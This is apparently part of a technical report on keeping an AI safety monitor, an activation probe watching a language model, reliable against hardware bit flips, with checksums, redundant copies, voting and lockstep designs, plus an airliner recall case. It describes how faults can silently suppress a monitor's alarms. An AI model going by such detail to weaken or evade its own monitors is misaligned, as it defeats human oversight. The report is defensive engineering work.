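| 30 (top exponent bit) | 18–30% | up to 24% |
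| 31 (sign) | 18–30% | far fewer than bit 30 |

Crashes are common at every position because many registers hold addresses, and any wrong bit in an address can cause a crash. The low figures for silent corruption in the first row may be too low because the campaign skipped bit 14. GPUs often pack two 16-bit numbers into one register, which makes bit 14 the top exponent bit of the lower number.

In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined the wrong outputs caused by soft errors, which are bit flips that leave the hardware undamaged. They flipped random bits in stored weights, at rates from one bit in a trillion to one in ten thousand. They tested three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics problems, and a larger group of similarly sized models on programming problems. They ran ten trials per setting, and the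 whole study took 3,200 GPU-hours. The paper doesn't give the total number of injected flips.

At low error rates, most corrupted answers were fluent but contained faulty reasoning. As the rate rose in the mathematics test, some answers switched language or broke off early, and eventually the models produced nonsense. The change was abrupt in the programming test, where all corrupted answers were nonsense above one flipped bit in a billion.

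We can learn little about hardware faults from the lowest flip rates. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights has about 112 billion bits, so at one flip per trillion bits, ten trials would contain about one flip altogether. Most of the faulty reasoning at that rate probably came from the model's ordinary mistakes. At one flip per billion bits, the same model would have about 112 flips at once, far more than in the fault model for the probe.

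Neither study measured how many changed answers were wrong, since Chai and colleagues counted any changed token as silent corruption. Yamamoto and Matsuura measured this by flipping single bits in the memory where Qwen3-8B keeps its intermediate results for a shared prompt, then making 188,340 comparisons between faulty and healthy answers. Flips in the top fraction bit changed 13 percent of the correct programming answers, but only about 2 percent of those changes made the answer wrong. On trivia questions, the same flips changed 0.5 percent of the correct answers, and 59 percent of those changes made the answer wrong. Counting changed answers is therefore a poor way to estimate how many are wrong.

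### Do neural networks tolerate most faults?

Many engineers believe that neural networks tolerate most hardware errors without help. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) build on this idea in *ReaLM*, arguing that recomputing after every detected error wastes energy because a language model's performance doesn't drop noticeably until errors become frequent.

The measurements largely support this for language models. Chai and colleagues found no change in nearly four out of five runs with one flip. Huang and colleagues injected single flips into three models on 13 tasks, ten times for each test question. Average accuracy on a task never fell by more than about five percentage points. In a large network, each number usually contributes little, and later layers can dampen an error from an earlier one. The literature review in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*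 (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) also reports that larger networks generally withstand flips better than small ones.

But the averages include many harmless flips. When Huang and colleagues flipped only the top exponent bit in one model, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions dropped from 84 to about 63 percent, a severe loss given that guessing would get about half right. Xie and colleagues also leave out permanent defects because they consider these fairly easy to detect, but ByteDance's standard stress tests missed most of its defective GPUs.

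A linear probe has almost none of the features that protect a large network. It has no later layers to dampen an error, and its score is compared directly with the threshold. The closest equivalent inside a language model is the final layer, which computes a weighted sum of activations for every possible next token. In Chai and colleagues' tests, the final layer was the most vulnerable component in all six models. In the smallest Qwen3 model, more than 18 percent of the errors that reached the final layer's output changed the generated text, compared with about 3 to 6 percent for the main components of the earlier layers.

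Wen and colleagues found the final layer less sensitive than those components, but they injected errors at a fixed rate per bit, so larger components received more bit flips. One group of layers held over 60 percent of the parameters. Vulnerability per error is the more useful measure for the probe.

Huang and colleagues also found that layers that compress many numbers into fewer tend to amplify errors, while layers that expand them dilute errors. The probe compresses 4,096 numbers into one, so it may amplify errors too. This is consistent with the evidence above but only suggestive, because their explanation is based on comparing a handful of layer types.

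The watched model's tolerance for errors doesn't help the probe much either. A probe at a middle layer reads the activations before later layers can dampen an error, so the probe may give a wrong verdict even when the model's answer is good. It is unclear which layers are safest to read. Huang and colleagues found the last three or four layers most vulnerable, Xie and colleagues found the early ones more vulnerable, and Chai and colleagues found that it depended on the model. The tester therefore has to measure the effect of errors at the layer the probe uses.

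Normalisation can make a fault worse by letting one wrong activation shrink all the others. Language models rescale their activations to a standard size, and Xie and colleagues found that components just before this step were especially sensitive to errors. Suppose one of 4,096 activations becomes a million while the rest are around 1. A common form of normalisation divides them all by their root mean square, which is now about 15,600. The wrong value becomes 64 and the others shrink to less than a ten-thousandth. A probe that reads the activations after this step loses nearly all its evidence, though every number it reads looks reasonable.

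Flips in the top exponent bit are dangerous for the probe as well as for language models, because the danger follows from the number format. The probe also needs to be tested for crashes and wrong addresses. The percentages measured on language models and the error rates at which those models start to fail do not carry over to the probe. The probe is fragile when an error hits it, but it is so small that at one flip per billion bits, only about one in 15,000 copies would have a flip in its weights. The results apply more directly to a monitor that is itself a language model. Fluent answers with faulty reasoning are a particular worry in such a monitor, because a wrong "harmless" verdict would look normal.

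### Tests on actual monitors

A literature search found no study that injected random hardware faults into a guard model (a language model that screens text for harmful content), another text safety classifier or an activation probe. One may exist, but designers have no known published failure rate to start from.

The nearest match is the malware-detector study by Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues, which evaluated 453,174 faults. Its main comparison includes 40 detectors based on weighted sums, which are either linear models or small neural networks. On average, 14.3 percent of the faults in these detectors cut the share of malware caught by at least five percentage points, compared with 5.7 percent of the faults in decision trees. These detectors have at most 16 inputs each, so they are again too small to give an estimate for the probe.

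For language models, the closest test is one of Yamamoto and Matsuura's tasks, in which the prompt told the model to refuse medical questions. They tested each of 89 questions that the model normally refused with 30 flips in the top fraction bit, for a total of 2,670 trials. About 17 percent of the responses changed, but only 12 broke the rule. Those 12 came from two of the questions, and in each the model began with the required refusal and then made a medical claim.

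### How many trials are enough

Suppose a campaign ends without a single missed alarm. The true probability p of a missed alarm per trial could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0, and for small p, p ≈ 3/n

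Supporting the claim that fewer than one fault in 10,000 causes a missed alarm therefore takes about 30,000 trials with no missed alarms. If one alarm is missed, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, and the same claim takes about 47,000 trials. At the published GPU fault rate, supporting the 3 percent limit in the running example would take only about 100 trials with no missed alarms. If the true fault rate is a hundred times higher, it would take about 10,000.

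An unprotected probe would probably fail even the smaller test if the faults were random flips in its weights, because a 3 percent miss rate would produce about three missed alarms in 100 trials on average. The rule becomes useful once the designer has added protection and wants to show that it works.

Small test campaigns prove very little, since ten trials without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about 26 percent. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) set 40 percent of the weights in a small image classifier to zero and repeated the test five times. Average accuracy was 70 percent, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. Accuracy depended so much on which weights were zeroed that the average is a poor guide to any single case.

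The formula also requires independent trials, so the tester should draw a new fault and a new input for each one. Testing 30 faults on 1,000 inputs gives 30,000 results, but if none of those 30 faults is harmful, adding inputs won't reveal that harmful faults exist. A set of inputs can also miss the vulnerable ones. Without the two vulnerable medical questions, there would have been no failures in 2,610 trials, and the formula would have given an upper bound of about 0.11 percent, well below the 0.45 percent observed with those questions included.

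Only inputs that should raise the alarm count towards n, because a harmless input can't produce a missed alarm. If a tester replays 30,000 samples of normal traffic and one in 1,000 is dangerous, only 30 trials could have revealed a missed alarm. The upper bound is then about 10 percent instead of 0.01 percent. Dangerous inputs also count only if the healthy probe catches them.

A test set of obviously dangerous inputs would also make a probe look more robust than it is. If a probe has a weight of 0.02 and the matching activation is 1, flipping the weight's sign lowers the score by 0.04. A token that scored 3 above the threshold still triggers the alarm, but one that scored 0.03 above it no longer does. Yamamoto and Matsuura saw a similar pattern in their trivia test, where all the harm fell on the 11 percent of questions that the model sometimes got wrong even without a fault.

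Inputs near the threshold best reveal weaknesses, but testing only those would overstate the overall rate of missed alarms. A tester should therefore use one set that reflects the dangerous inputs expected in service and another of inputs near the threshold, and report the results separately.

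## Protecting stored weights, thresholds and settings

An error in a stored weight or threshold affects every verdict until the next reload, so it makes sense to protect stored data first. Stored data is also the easiest part of a monitor to protect, because a program can check at any time that the probe's weights still match the released values. The probe's score for the next token can't be checked this way, because nobody knows the correct score in advance.

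Besides the 4,096 weights, memory holds the constant, the threshold, the number of the layer to read, the action to take on an alarm and the switch that turns the probe on. An error in any of these other values can silence the probe.

### Codes that protect each word

The protection with the least overhead is to store a parity bit with each 16-bit weight. The bit records whether the number of ones is odd or even, so it doesn't detect an even number of flips. It also doesn't identify which bit flipped, so it can't be used to repair the weight.

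*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) reviews Weight Nulling, a scheme that uses the lowest bit of each weight as a parity bit and so needs no extra storage. If the parity is wrong, the scheme sets the weight to zero. That would suit the probe quite well, since losing one product out of 4,096 does far less harm than a flipped top exponent bit. It would be a bad rule for the threshold, because a threshold of zero would set off an alarm at every positive score. In the paper's simulations, Weight Nulling also missed a quarter of the faults that spanned two neighbouring bits and half of those that spanned sixteen.

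Error-correcting memory uses several parity bits, each covering a different selection of positions. A small textbook version of the Hamming code has seven positions, which hold four data bits and three check bits, with the checks numbered 1, 2 and 4. Each position is covered by the checks whose numbers add up to its own. If the bit at position 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail and check 1 passes, so the memory flips the bit at position 2 + 4 = 6 back. An extra parity bit over the whole word distinguishes single flips from double flips. A single flip makes the overall parity wrong, but if the overall parity is right and some checks fail, two bits have flipped and the memory reports an error it can't correct.

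GPUs typically have 16 check bits for each block of 256 data bits, adding 6.25 percent to storage. Sixteen check bits give 65,536 possible patterns, and 272 of them each identify a single flipped bit. If many bits flip at random, the pattern has about a 0.4 percent chance of matching one of those 272, in which case the memory wrongly changes a healthy bit. It reports nearly all other such errors. Manufacturers can also use the same 16 bits to repair any damage within one group of eight bits, but more patterns then trigger a repair, and by Ko and colleagues' figures the memory misses about 13 percent of the errors it can't correct. Correcting only single-bit errors is better for a monitor, because reloading 8 kilobytes after a reported error takes almost no time, while a wrong repair could silence the probe for weeks.

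Errors too large for the error-correcting code to fix are fairly common in the stacked memory next to a GPU, where one defective driver circuit can corrupt 32 bits at once. Ko and colleagues cite 72 interruptions from uncorrectable memory errors during Meta's 54-day training run on 16,384 GPUs. That is one every 18 hours, or one per 295,000 GPU-hours, roughly ten times the published rate of silent corruption. The hardware reported these errors, whereas silent corruption goes unreported.

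Memory codes also stop protecting a value once it leaves the memory. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, points out that error-correcting memory in airliners doesn't cover bit flips in the processor's caches and registers. The probe uses the same 8 kilobytes for every token, so a chip could keep them in a cache for a long time, where only the cache's own code (if it has one) protects them. One countermeasure Daniels lists from DO-248C, a guidance document for aviation software, is to flush the cache periodically so that the chip fetches the data from memory again.

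### Checksums over the whole probe

A checksum is a short number computed from a whole block of data. The cyclic redundancy check (CRC) treats the block as a long binary number, divides it by a fixed one using arithmetic without carries, and keeps the remainder as the checksum. To check the block later, a program repeats the division and compares the remainders. The usual 32-bit version catches any one, two or three flipped bits in a block the size of the probe, and any damage confined to 32 consecutive bits. Larger random damage has about a one in four billion chance of going undetected. For a 16-bit checksum the chance would be one in 65,536, or 0.0015 percent, which is consistent with Ko and colleagues' simulation, where a 16-bit CRC missed about 0.002 percent of the faults that scrambled a whole block.

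A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 detects changes as a CRC does, but it produces a longer value and takes more computation. It has no practical advantage against random faults, but it helps against attackers, who can easily choose bit flips that leave a CRC unchanged but have no feasible way to do that with a hash. This protection only works if the attacker can't also replace the reference value.

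Neither method can repair errors, so after a mismatch the program has to load a clean copy and check it too. If the same address fails again, the memory cell is probably defective and the program should move the probe to other memory.

The reference checksum should come from the release process. If a server calculates it from the copy it has just loaded, the checksums will match even if a weight was corrupted on the way from the disk. The program must also check the copy that the probe uses, because a correct file on disk doesn't rule out an error in the GPU's memory.

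### Three copies, one inverted

Checksums are awkward for values that change during operation, such as a threshold that operators adjust, because every legitimate change requires a new reference checksum. If there are only a few such values, storing three copies of each is simpler. Daniels helped do this for the landing gear system of the Airbus A380 in the early 2000s. The software kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted. If a bit flip corrupted one copy, the software restored it from another and recorded the event in permanent memory.

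Suppose the monitor stores its threshold as the 8-bit whole number 90.

| Situation | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C, stored inverted | C inverted back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 01011010 (90) | 01011010 (90) | 10100101 | 01011010 (90) |
| One flip in A | 00011010 (26) | 01011010 (90) | 10100101 | 01011010 (90) |
| Flips in A and B at different positions | 00011010 (26) | 01011000 (88) | 10100101 | 01011010 (90) |
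| A fault clears all three copies | 00000000 (0) | 00000000 (0) | 00000000 | 11111111 (255) |

To read the threshold, the program inverts C back and takes the majority at each bit position. When one bit in A has flipped, B and C still form a correct majority, and the program writes 90 back into A. In the third row, no two copies match as whole numbers, but every bit position still has a correct majority, so the result is again 90.

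The last row shows why one copy is stored inverted. Three ordinary copies would all contain zero and agree. With one inverted, the majority is still wrongly zero, but the copies disagree at all eight positions. The program should treat such a wide disagreement as damage it can't repair, and reload the value.

The scheme fails if the same bit flips in both A and B, because the two wrong copies then outvote the right one. The copies should therefore be far apart in memory, since a single defective driver circuit could corrupt two 16-bit copies stored side by side. The vote also protects only the stored value, so protecting against errors in the later arithmetic requires a vote between whole computations.

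An on/off setting stored as a single bit can flip unnoticed, so it needs similar protection. The program can instead store "on" as 01011010 and "off" as 10100101, which differ at all eight positions, and treat every other pattern as an error. DO-248C also recommends rewriting hardware settings often.

For the probe, the extra storage is small in every case:

| Protection | Detects | Corrects | Extra storage for 8 kilobytes |
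|---|---|---|---|
| Parity bit per weight | Odd numbers of flips | Nothing | 512 bytes |
| Error-correcting GPU memory | Two flips per 256-bit block, most larger errors | One flip per block | 512 bytes, built into the hardware |
| 32-bit CRC | Up to three flips, nearly all larger damage | Nothing; needs a clean copy | 4 bytes |
| SHA-256 hash | Practically any change | Nothing; needs a clean copy | 32 bytes |
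| Three copies, one inverted | Any damage to one copy, clearing of all three | Any damage to one copy | 16 kilobytes |

A sensible combination would be error-correcting memory underneath, a CRC over the weights, and three copies of the threshold and the settings.

### How often to check

When the program checks the weights only periodically, a fault can go undetected until the next check. If the checks are T apart and a fault is equally likely at any moment, the average delay is T/2. The exposure is the number of verdicts the probe gives during that delay.

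Suppose the watched model produces 1,000 tokens per second across all its users, and the probe should raise one genuine alarm per week.

| Checking interval | Average time with the fault | Verdicts in that time | Genuine alarms due in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 3.5 days | 302 million | 0.5 |
| One day | 12 hours | 43 million | 0.07 |
| One hour | 30 minutes | 1.8 million | 0.003 |
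| One minute | 30 seconds | 30,000 | 0.00005 |

The running example allows one missed alarm per 100 million hours. To find an interval that meets this limit, the designer multiplies the rate of flips, the share of flips that suppress an alarm, the rate of genuine alarms and the average time a fault is present:

missed alarms per hour = λ × s × a × T/2

A cautious value for λ is the rate estimated for aircraft at the peak of the November 2025 storm, about one flip in the probe per 2,000 hours. The earlier estimate for s was 1/32, and one alarm per week gives a = 1/168 per hour. With these values, the result reaches the limit of 10⁻⁸ when T is about 13 minutes. Checking every minute would use only about 8 percent of that limit and leave the rest for other kinds of fault. On the ground, with error-correcting memory, the rate should be far lower.

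A fault lasts T/2 on average, but one that occurs just after a check lasts for the whole interval, plus the time needed to reload the weights.

Checking something this small takes almost no time, so it can be done often. At a modest gigabyte per second, a CRC over 8 kilobytes takes about 8 microseconds. When a check fails, any verdict since the last successful check may be wrong, but a short interval makes it possible to repeat those verdicts. At one check per minute, they cover at most 60,000 tokens, whose activations fill about half a gigabyte. A server could keep the activations until the next check and, if it fails, score them again with clean weights. That would be too late to block an action but could still reveal a missed alarm within a minute or so.

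### Monitors with billions of weights

A language-model monitor with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, about two million times as much as the probe. Ko and colleagues tested a Llama model with one billion weights by flipping only top exponent bits in its weights and activations. With an average of 1.5 flips per trial, accuracy fell almost to chance in 10 of 100 trials.

Storing such a model three times would take 48 gigabytes. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the model's own output as a kind of checksum. The server runs a fixed test input through the model to generate one token and compares the numbers in the final layer with a stored reference of less than a kilobyte. Any difference counts as an error. In the strictest setting, the server runs this test after every prompt and holds back the reply until the model passes.

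To repair weights, the server first clears the cache and repeats the test. If the error remains, it compares each layer's output with a reference to find the damaged layer. It then compares the outputs of that layer's weight matrix and a rotated copy to narrow the damage down to certain columns and rows. Finally, it calculates the original weights from stored linear equations, treating each weight's bits as a whole number to avoid rounding errors. This method can restore up to 50 weights per layer and needs repair data equal to 1.9 to 5 percent of the model's memory. According to the paper, it is more than 100 times faster than a full reload.

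Tahmasivand and colleagues injected 500,000 single flips into each of ten models. Longer test inputs caught more of them but took more time:

| Length of test input | Single flips caught | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 40 tokens | 81–99.6% | 0.6–1.5% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1–99.8% | 1.0–7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96.8–99.9% | 3.5–28.9% |

The paper's headline figure of more than 94 percent matches the average at 200 tokens, so some models did worse. Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits. Tahmasivand and colleagues call these flips safe because they didn't noticeably change perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Stable perplexity is weaker evidence of safety for a monitor, because a small change could still reverse a verdict close to the threshold.

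The exact comparison also requires that a healthy model always produce the same numbers. Yamamoto and Matsuura's experience with batches suggests that the server would have to run the test under fixed conditions. The LM-Fix paper doesn't compare the method with an ordinary checksum. The GPU it used can read about two terabytes per second, so reading 16 gigabytes takes around 8 milliseconds, and a CRC would catch any single-bit flip. Unlike a checksum, LM-Fix could also catch some errors in caches and arithmetic, because its test uses the same circuits as the real work.

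RangeGuard, which Ko and colleagues propose, would change the memory hardware. It divides all possible values into a few ranges and uses the 16 check bits to protect each value's range instead of its individual bits. When the processor writes a block, the memory controller works out each value's range, calculates the check bits from these ranges and stores those bits with the data. When the processor reads the block, the controller works out the ranges again and uses the check bits to find any that have changed. It then replaces each damaged value with a typical value from the correct range.

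One of the paper's example tables for bfloat16 has four ranges: below 2, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8, and 8 or more. If a weight of 0.5 turns into 1.7 × 10³⁸, the controller finds that it belongs in the lowest range and replaces it with 0.5, the typical value for that range. A weight of 0.02 would also come back as 0.5, which is 25 times too large but harmless compared with 10³⁸. Ko and colleagues' circuit checks only exponents, so it would apparently miss a flipped sign.

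In simulations with a billion trials for each type of fault, one version of RangeGuard handled every fault of up to 32 neighbouring bits, and another handled two such faults at once. Protected language models kept nearly their normal accuracy at error rates at least a thousand times higher than those at which unprotected models began to fail. RangeGuard needs no extra storage and slowed a simulated GPU by an average of 0.008 percent.

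These figures overstate the benefit for a monitor. The conventional memory in the comparison could repair almost none of the 32-bit faults, but it detected 99.996 percent of them. An operator who can reload the weights after a detected fault gains little from an approximate repair. RangeGuard mainly helps large models keep running when memory errors are frequent. It also lets the operating system keep exact protection for selected regions of memory, which would be the better choice for a probe and its threshold. It is still a design, and using it would require new memory controllers.

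### The A320 recall

Aviation regulators have long required protection against flipped bits, but an update can remove it. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when the Airbus A320's nose suddenly dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary report, reprinted in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The crew diverted to Tampa. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, adds that the autopilot corrected the movement after four to five seconds. The drop probably happened during a switchover between the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which control the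 aircraft's pitch and roll.

Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator with real aircraft components and, as SIDC reports, ruled out everything except a bit flip caused by radiation. On 28 November it sent airlines an alert, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025). One type of computer, the ELAC B, was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software standard L104, but not when it ran earlier software. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to return to the previous standard, L103+, before the next flight, which took about three working hours. Where mechanics couldn't load the old software on board, they had to swap the computers.

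European and US regulators made the change compulsory the same day. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that it affected about 550 of the 2,007 US-registered aircraft of these types. The recall covered around 6,000 aircraft worldwide, and fewer than 100 still needed the change by 1 December, according to SIDC.

The NTSB's preliminary report mentions "a concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor". It attributes this concern to Airbus's assessment but doesn't state a probable cause. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the agency's records, still described the investigation as ongoing in late August 2026.

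A few days after the recall, Daniels (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, guessed that L104 had added a new function without protecting the critical data it needed. In his 2026 article, he suspects more specifically that the other computer channels didn't cross-check the new function and that the software didn't keep three copies of its critical data. He says this is a guess and that Airbus has released no further information. His explanation fits the known facts, but so would other explanations. For example, L104 might have kept three copies but used one without comparing it with the others.

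Airbus found that the ELAC B was safe with the old software and vulnerable with the new. So even if Daniels is wrong, a software update can remove protection from hardware that nobody has changed.

The same could easily happen to the probe. A developer might add a second threshold for a new kind of harm and store it outside the block that the checksum covers, and all the old checks would still pass. After every update, a tester should flip each stored bit in turn, including those of the settings, and confirm that the monitor detects or corrects the error. At 8 microseconds per checksum, testing every bit of the weights, the constant and the threshold takes about half a second. Keeping the previous release ready to load would also help, since the airlines could fix most of their aircraft within days only because L103+ already existed.

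## Repeating the computation and comparing the results

Since no checksum can confirm the probe's score, the most direct check is to compute the score again and compare the two results. Rerunning the probe takes about 8,000 operations per token, while rerunning a watched model with eight billion weights takes about 16 billion, roughly two million times as many.

Because of this difference, designers will usually repeat only the probe, which protects only the last step. If the model's GPU corrupts the activations before the probe reads them, every copy of the probe computes the same wrong score, and comparing the scores doesn't reveal the error. Catching it requires rerunning the model too, at least through the layer the probe reads. If that takes too much compute to do for every token, an operator could do it for a random sample, or just before the model takes an irreversible action.

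### Twice on the same chip

Running the probe twice on one chip needs no extra hardware and catches most transient faults, because a particle strike that corrupts a running sum in one run is very unlikely to corrupt it identically in the next. The second run should fetch the weights and activations from memory again, because otherwise both runs would use the same corrupted value if there were one in the cache.

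Running a computation twice can expose a persistent defect because real defective processors often don't repeat their errors exactly. If a multiplier always got a certain product wrong, both runs would give the same wrong score and the comparison would pass. But *ITHICA* found its additional defective servers at Google mainly by running individual instructions twice and comparing the results. These comparisons missed only six of the 64 servers that the programs' own checks exposed, probably because the errors repeated exactly or because the tool hadn't duplicated the affected instruction.

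A small simulation in the same paper shows how a permanent fault can make the same multiplication give two different answers. The fault holds the "first operand ready" signal at 1, so the first multiplication starts too early and uses zero instead of the operand. By the time the duplicate runs, the operand has arrived and the answer is right. On the 14 real servers that *ITHICA* tested most heavily, both results were wrong and differed from each other in 24 percent of the detected cases.

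These figures don't measure detection coverage for a monitor. Each test had at least 20 hours to catch a single mismatch, while a monitor has only one chance to catch an error on the token that matters. Comparing duplicates also can't detect errors that repeat exactly, so the share of errors it missed is unknown.

Making the second run different from the first should help expose defects. On one Google server, the defect showed up only when the duplicate ran several instructions later, and on another only when the program emptied the cache and fetched the value from main memory again. For the probe, the second run could shift all the weights and activations by one position. A GPU defect that zeroes every sixteenth product would then affect a different 256 products, and the two scores would almost certainly differ.

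### Two chips, or three and a vote

Repeating the computation on a second chip catches a defect in the first, even if the defect causes the same errors every time, as long as the second chip doesn't have the same defect. At 1,000 tokens per second, sending the activations to the second chip takes only about 8 megabytes per second of bandwidth.

When two copies disagree, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong. Often the monitor can handle this by raising an alarm if either copy does. It then misses a dangerous token only if both copies fail on it, but it raises the false alarms of both copies. With three copies and a majority vote, one faulty copy can neither suppress an alarm nor cause one. This requires a third copy and a voter, and the voter is hardware or software that can also fail.

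Redundancy can also hide a first failure until a second one occurs. *Copilot* (Pike, Wegmann and colleagues, 2012) describes a Boeing 777 that left Perth in August 2005 with an accelerometer that had already failed. The fault-tolerance software had switched to a backup without reporting the failure, so no mechanic replaced the part. When the backup failed too, the software went back to the first accelerometer, and the autopilot made violent changes to the aircraft's pitch and speed. A voting monitor should therefore record every disagreement, even when the majority verdict is right.

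### What a vote is worth

Suppose each copy has a probability p = 10⁻⁴ of missing an alarm on a dangerous token because of a hardware fault. If the copies fail independently, the vote fails when two or three of them fail together:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸

If three copies of a monitor each miss one alarm in 10,000 and fail independently, a majority vote among them misses about one in 33 million. But suppose 2 percent of each copy's failures have a common cause that makes all three fail at once. These shared failures add 0.02 × 10⁻⁴ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ to the probability of missing an alarm, about 70 times as much as the independent failures.

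| Share of failures with a common cause | Independent failures defeat the vote | Common causes defeat the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| 0.03% | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 50% | 0.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

Adding a fourth and fifth copy would cut the independent part to about 10⁻¹¹ but would not reduce the 2 × 10⁻⁶ from shared causes. Once a design has three copies, nearly all further improvement has to come from removing those shared causes.

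The bottom row of the table is plausible for three copies running on three cores of one processor, because many of Alibaba's faulty processors had a defect in every core. If the cores err on the same tokens, the vote would only halve the failure rate.

If the copies run on separate machines, they no longer share a chip, memory or power supply. Machines with the same type of chip still share its design flaws, so using different types helps. It may also help with manufacturing defects, since some designs have far more of them than others.

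Repeating a computation with the same program doesn't catch programming mistakes. The traditional remedy is to have separate teams write separate versions. Knight and Leveson tested how well this works in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a missile-defence problem, and every program ran on the same million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, each at its measured rate, two or more would have failed on the same input about 130 times. This happened 1,255 times, because different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

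Those were design errors in student programs, so the factor of ten doesn't carry over to hardware faults. But the result does show that a designer can't multiply the failure probabilities of separately written versions to get the chance that they fail together. The probe's sum is so simple that two teams are unlikely to both get it wrong. A shared mistake is more likely in the values that every version takes from the release, such as a wrong threshold or layer number.

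Some designs vary the network itself. *NAPER* (Rajagede, Santriaji and colleagues, 2025) protects small image classifiers by averaging the outputs of two networks that have the same structure but separately trained weights. For each layer, the program also stores the sum of the two networks' weights. If the weights no longer match a stored sum, a checksum identifies the damaged network. The program then runs only the other network and recovers the lost weights by subtracting the intact ones from the stored sum.

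On a slow device, three identical copies have to be smaller networks to answer within 200 milliseconds, and accuracy on a test with 100 categories of image fell from nearly 75 percent to about 67. NAPER kept about 74 percent. Rajagede and colleagues report that, averaged over their tests, NAPER gave 40 percent faster answers and 4.2 percent higher accuracy than triplication. The method handles only flipped bits in stored weights, not wrong arithmetic. The probe is too small to need NAPER, but an operator with a language-model monitor might well prefer two differently trained monitors to three identical ones, since the two would make different mistakes even on perfect hardware.

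### Lockstep and its cheaper relatives

Processors can also repeat a computation in hardware. In lockstep, two cores run the same program, and a circuit compares their outputs at every clock cycle. This catches nearly any fault in one core almost immediately, without changes to the software. It misses programming mistakes, data that was already wrong when both cores read it, and disturbances that affect both cores in the same way. Manufacturers offer lockstep mainly in small processors such as Arm's Cortex-R52, because it more than doubles the chip area and power of a core.

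*PEEK* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the second large core with four small ones. The large core runs the program, saves its registers at intervals and logs every value it reads from or writes to memory. A small core then repeats one segment of the program, starting from the saved registers and using the logged values, and compares its results with the large core's. If every segment passes and each one starts in the state where the previous one ended, the whole run was correct. The small cores are slower, but they keep up by checking several segments in parallel.

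On three sets of test programs, this slowed the large core by 1.6 to 2.6 percent on average. The small cores and the extra circuits increased its area by 27.3 percent and its power use by 29.4 percent. For comparison, two lockstep cores small enough to fit in the same area ran the programs 31 to 63 percent more slowly than full-sized ones.

PEEK's main advance over earlier designs is that it also checks the operating system. Earlier designs checked only ordinary program code, so they covered less than 90 percent of faults when running nearly all of the programs in one set for embedded devices. The gap is serious because the operating system contains the routines that handle memory errors and restart programs that hang.

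Wang and colleagues injected 50,000 to 100,000 transient and permanent faults per program into a gate-level model of the large core. PEEK detected more than 65 percent of them, mostly within one to two microseconds. About 30 percent had no effect, and fewer than 2 percent crashed the system before PEEK detected them. All the faults were in nine selected units, which make up over 80 percent of the core's area, excluding branch prediction. PEEK would not detect a value that was already wrong in memory, because the small cores read it from the log.

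*Safe-NEureka* applies the idea to a neural-network chip with a grid of 16 processing elements. In its redundant mode, the chip splits the grid into two halves that compute the same piece of the output one clock cycle apart, so that a brief disturbance doesn't hit the same step in both. A circuit compares the two results bit by bit before anything is written to memory, and if they differ, the chip computes that piece again. The controller takes up only about a tenth of the area, but it controls everything else, so the chip has three copies of it and uses the majority result.

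The designers injected 100,000 transient faults per test. Protection reduced the share that led to a wrong result from 6.5–7.6 percent to 0.20–0.25 percent. Most of the remaining failures came from faults in the protective parts themselves, the voters and the error-correction circuits. The protected chip is 15 percent larger and, in redundant mode, does 48 percent less work per second. For less critical jobs, its two halves can work on different data, which reduces the loss to about 5 percent.

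The tests didn't include permanent defects. A permanent defect in one half should cause a mismatch, but recomputing the piece on the same half would probably fail again, and the chip would keep retrying. The two halves also receive the same weights, so comparing their results can't detect a weight that was already wrong when it reached them.

An operator can't add lockstep to a GPU already in the data centre, but the probe is small enough that it could run on a different processor. At 1,000 tokens per second it needs about eight million operations per second, which a lockstep processor made for cars should manage easily.

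### Letting the compiler duplicate instructions

On an ordinary processor, a compiler can insert the repetition automatically, as Huang and Li (2026) explain in *Detecting Soft Errors in Parallel Software with LLM-tuned Instruction Duplication*. For each arithmetic instruction, the compiler adds a copy that uses different registers, so the program carries two chains of intermediate values. At the end of the chains, typically just before writing a result to shared memory, the program compares the two values and reports an error if they differ. Some instructions must not be duplicated. If two threads are adding to the same total, for example, a duplicated addition would count twice, so the compiler adds a check on the inputs instead.

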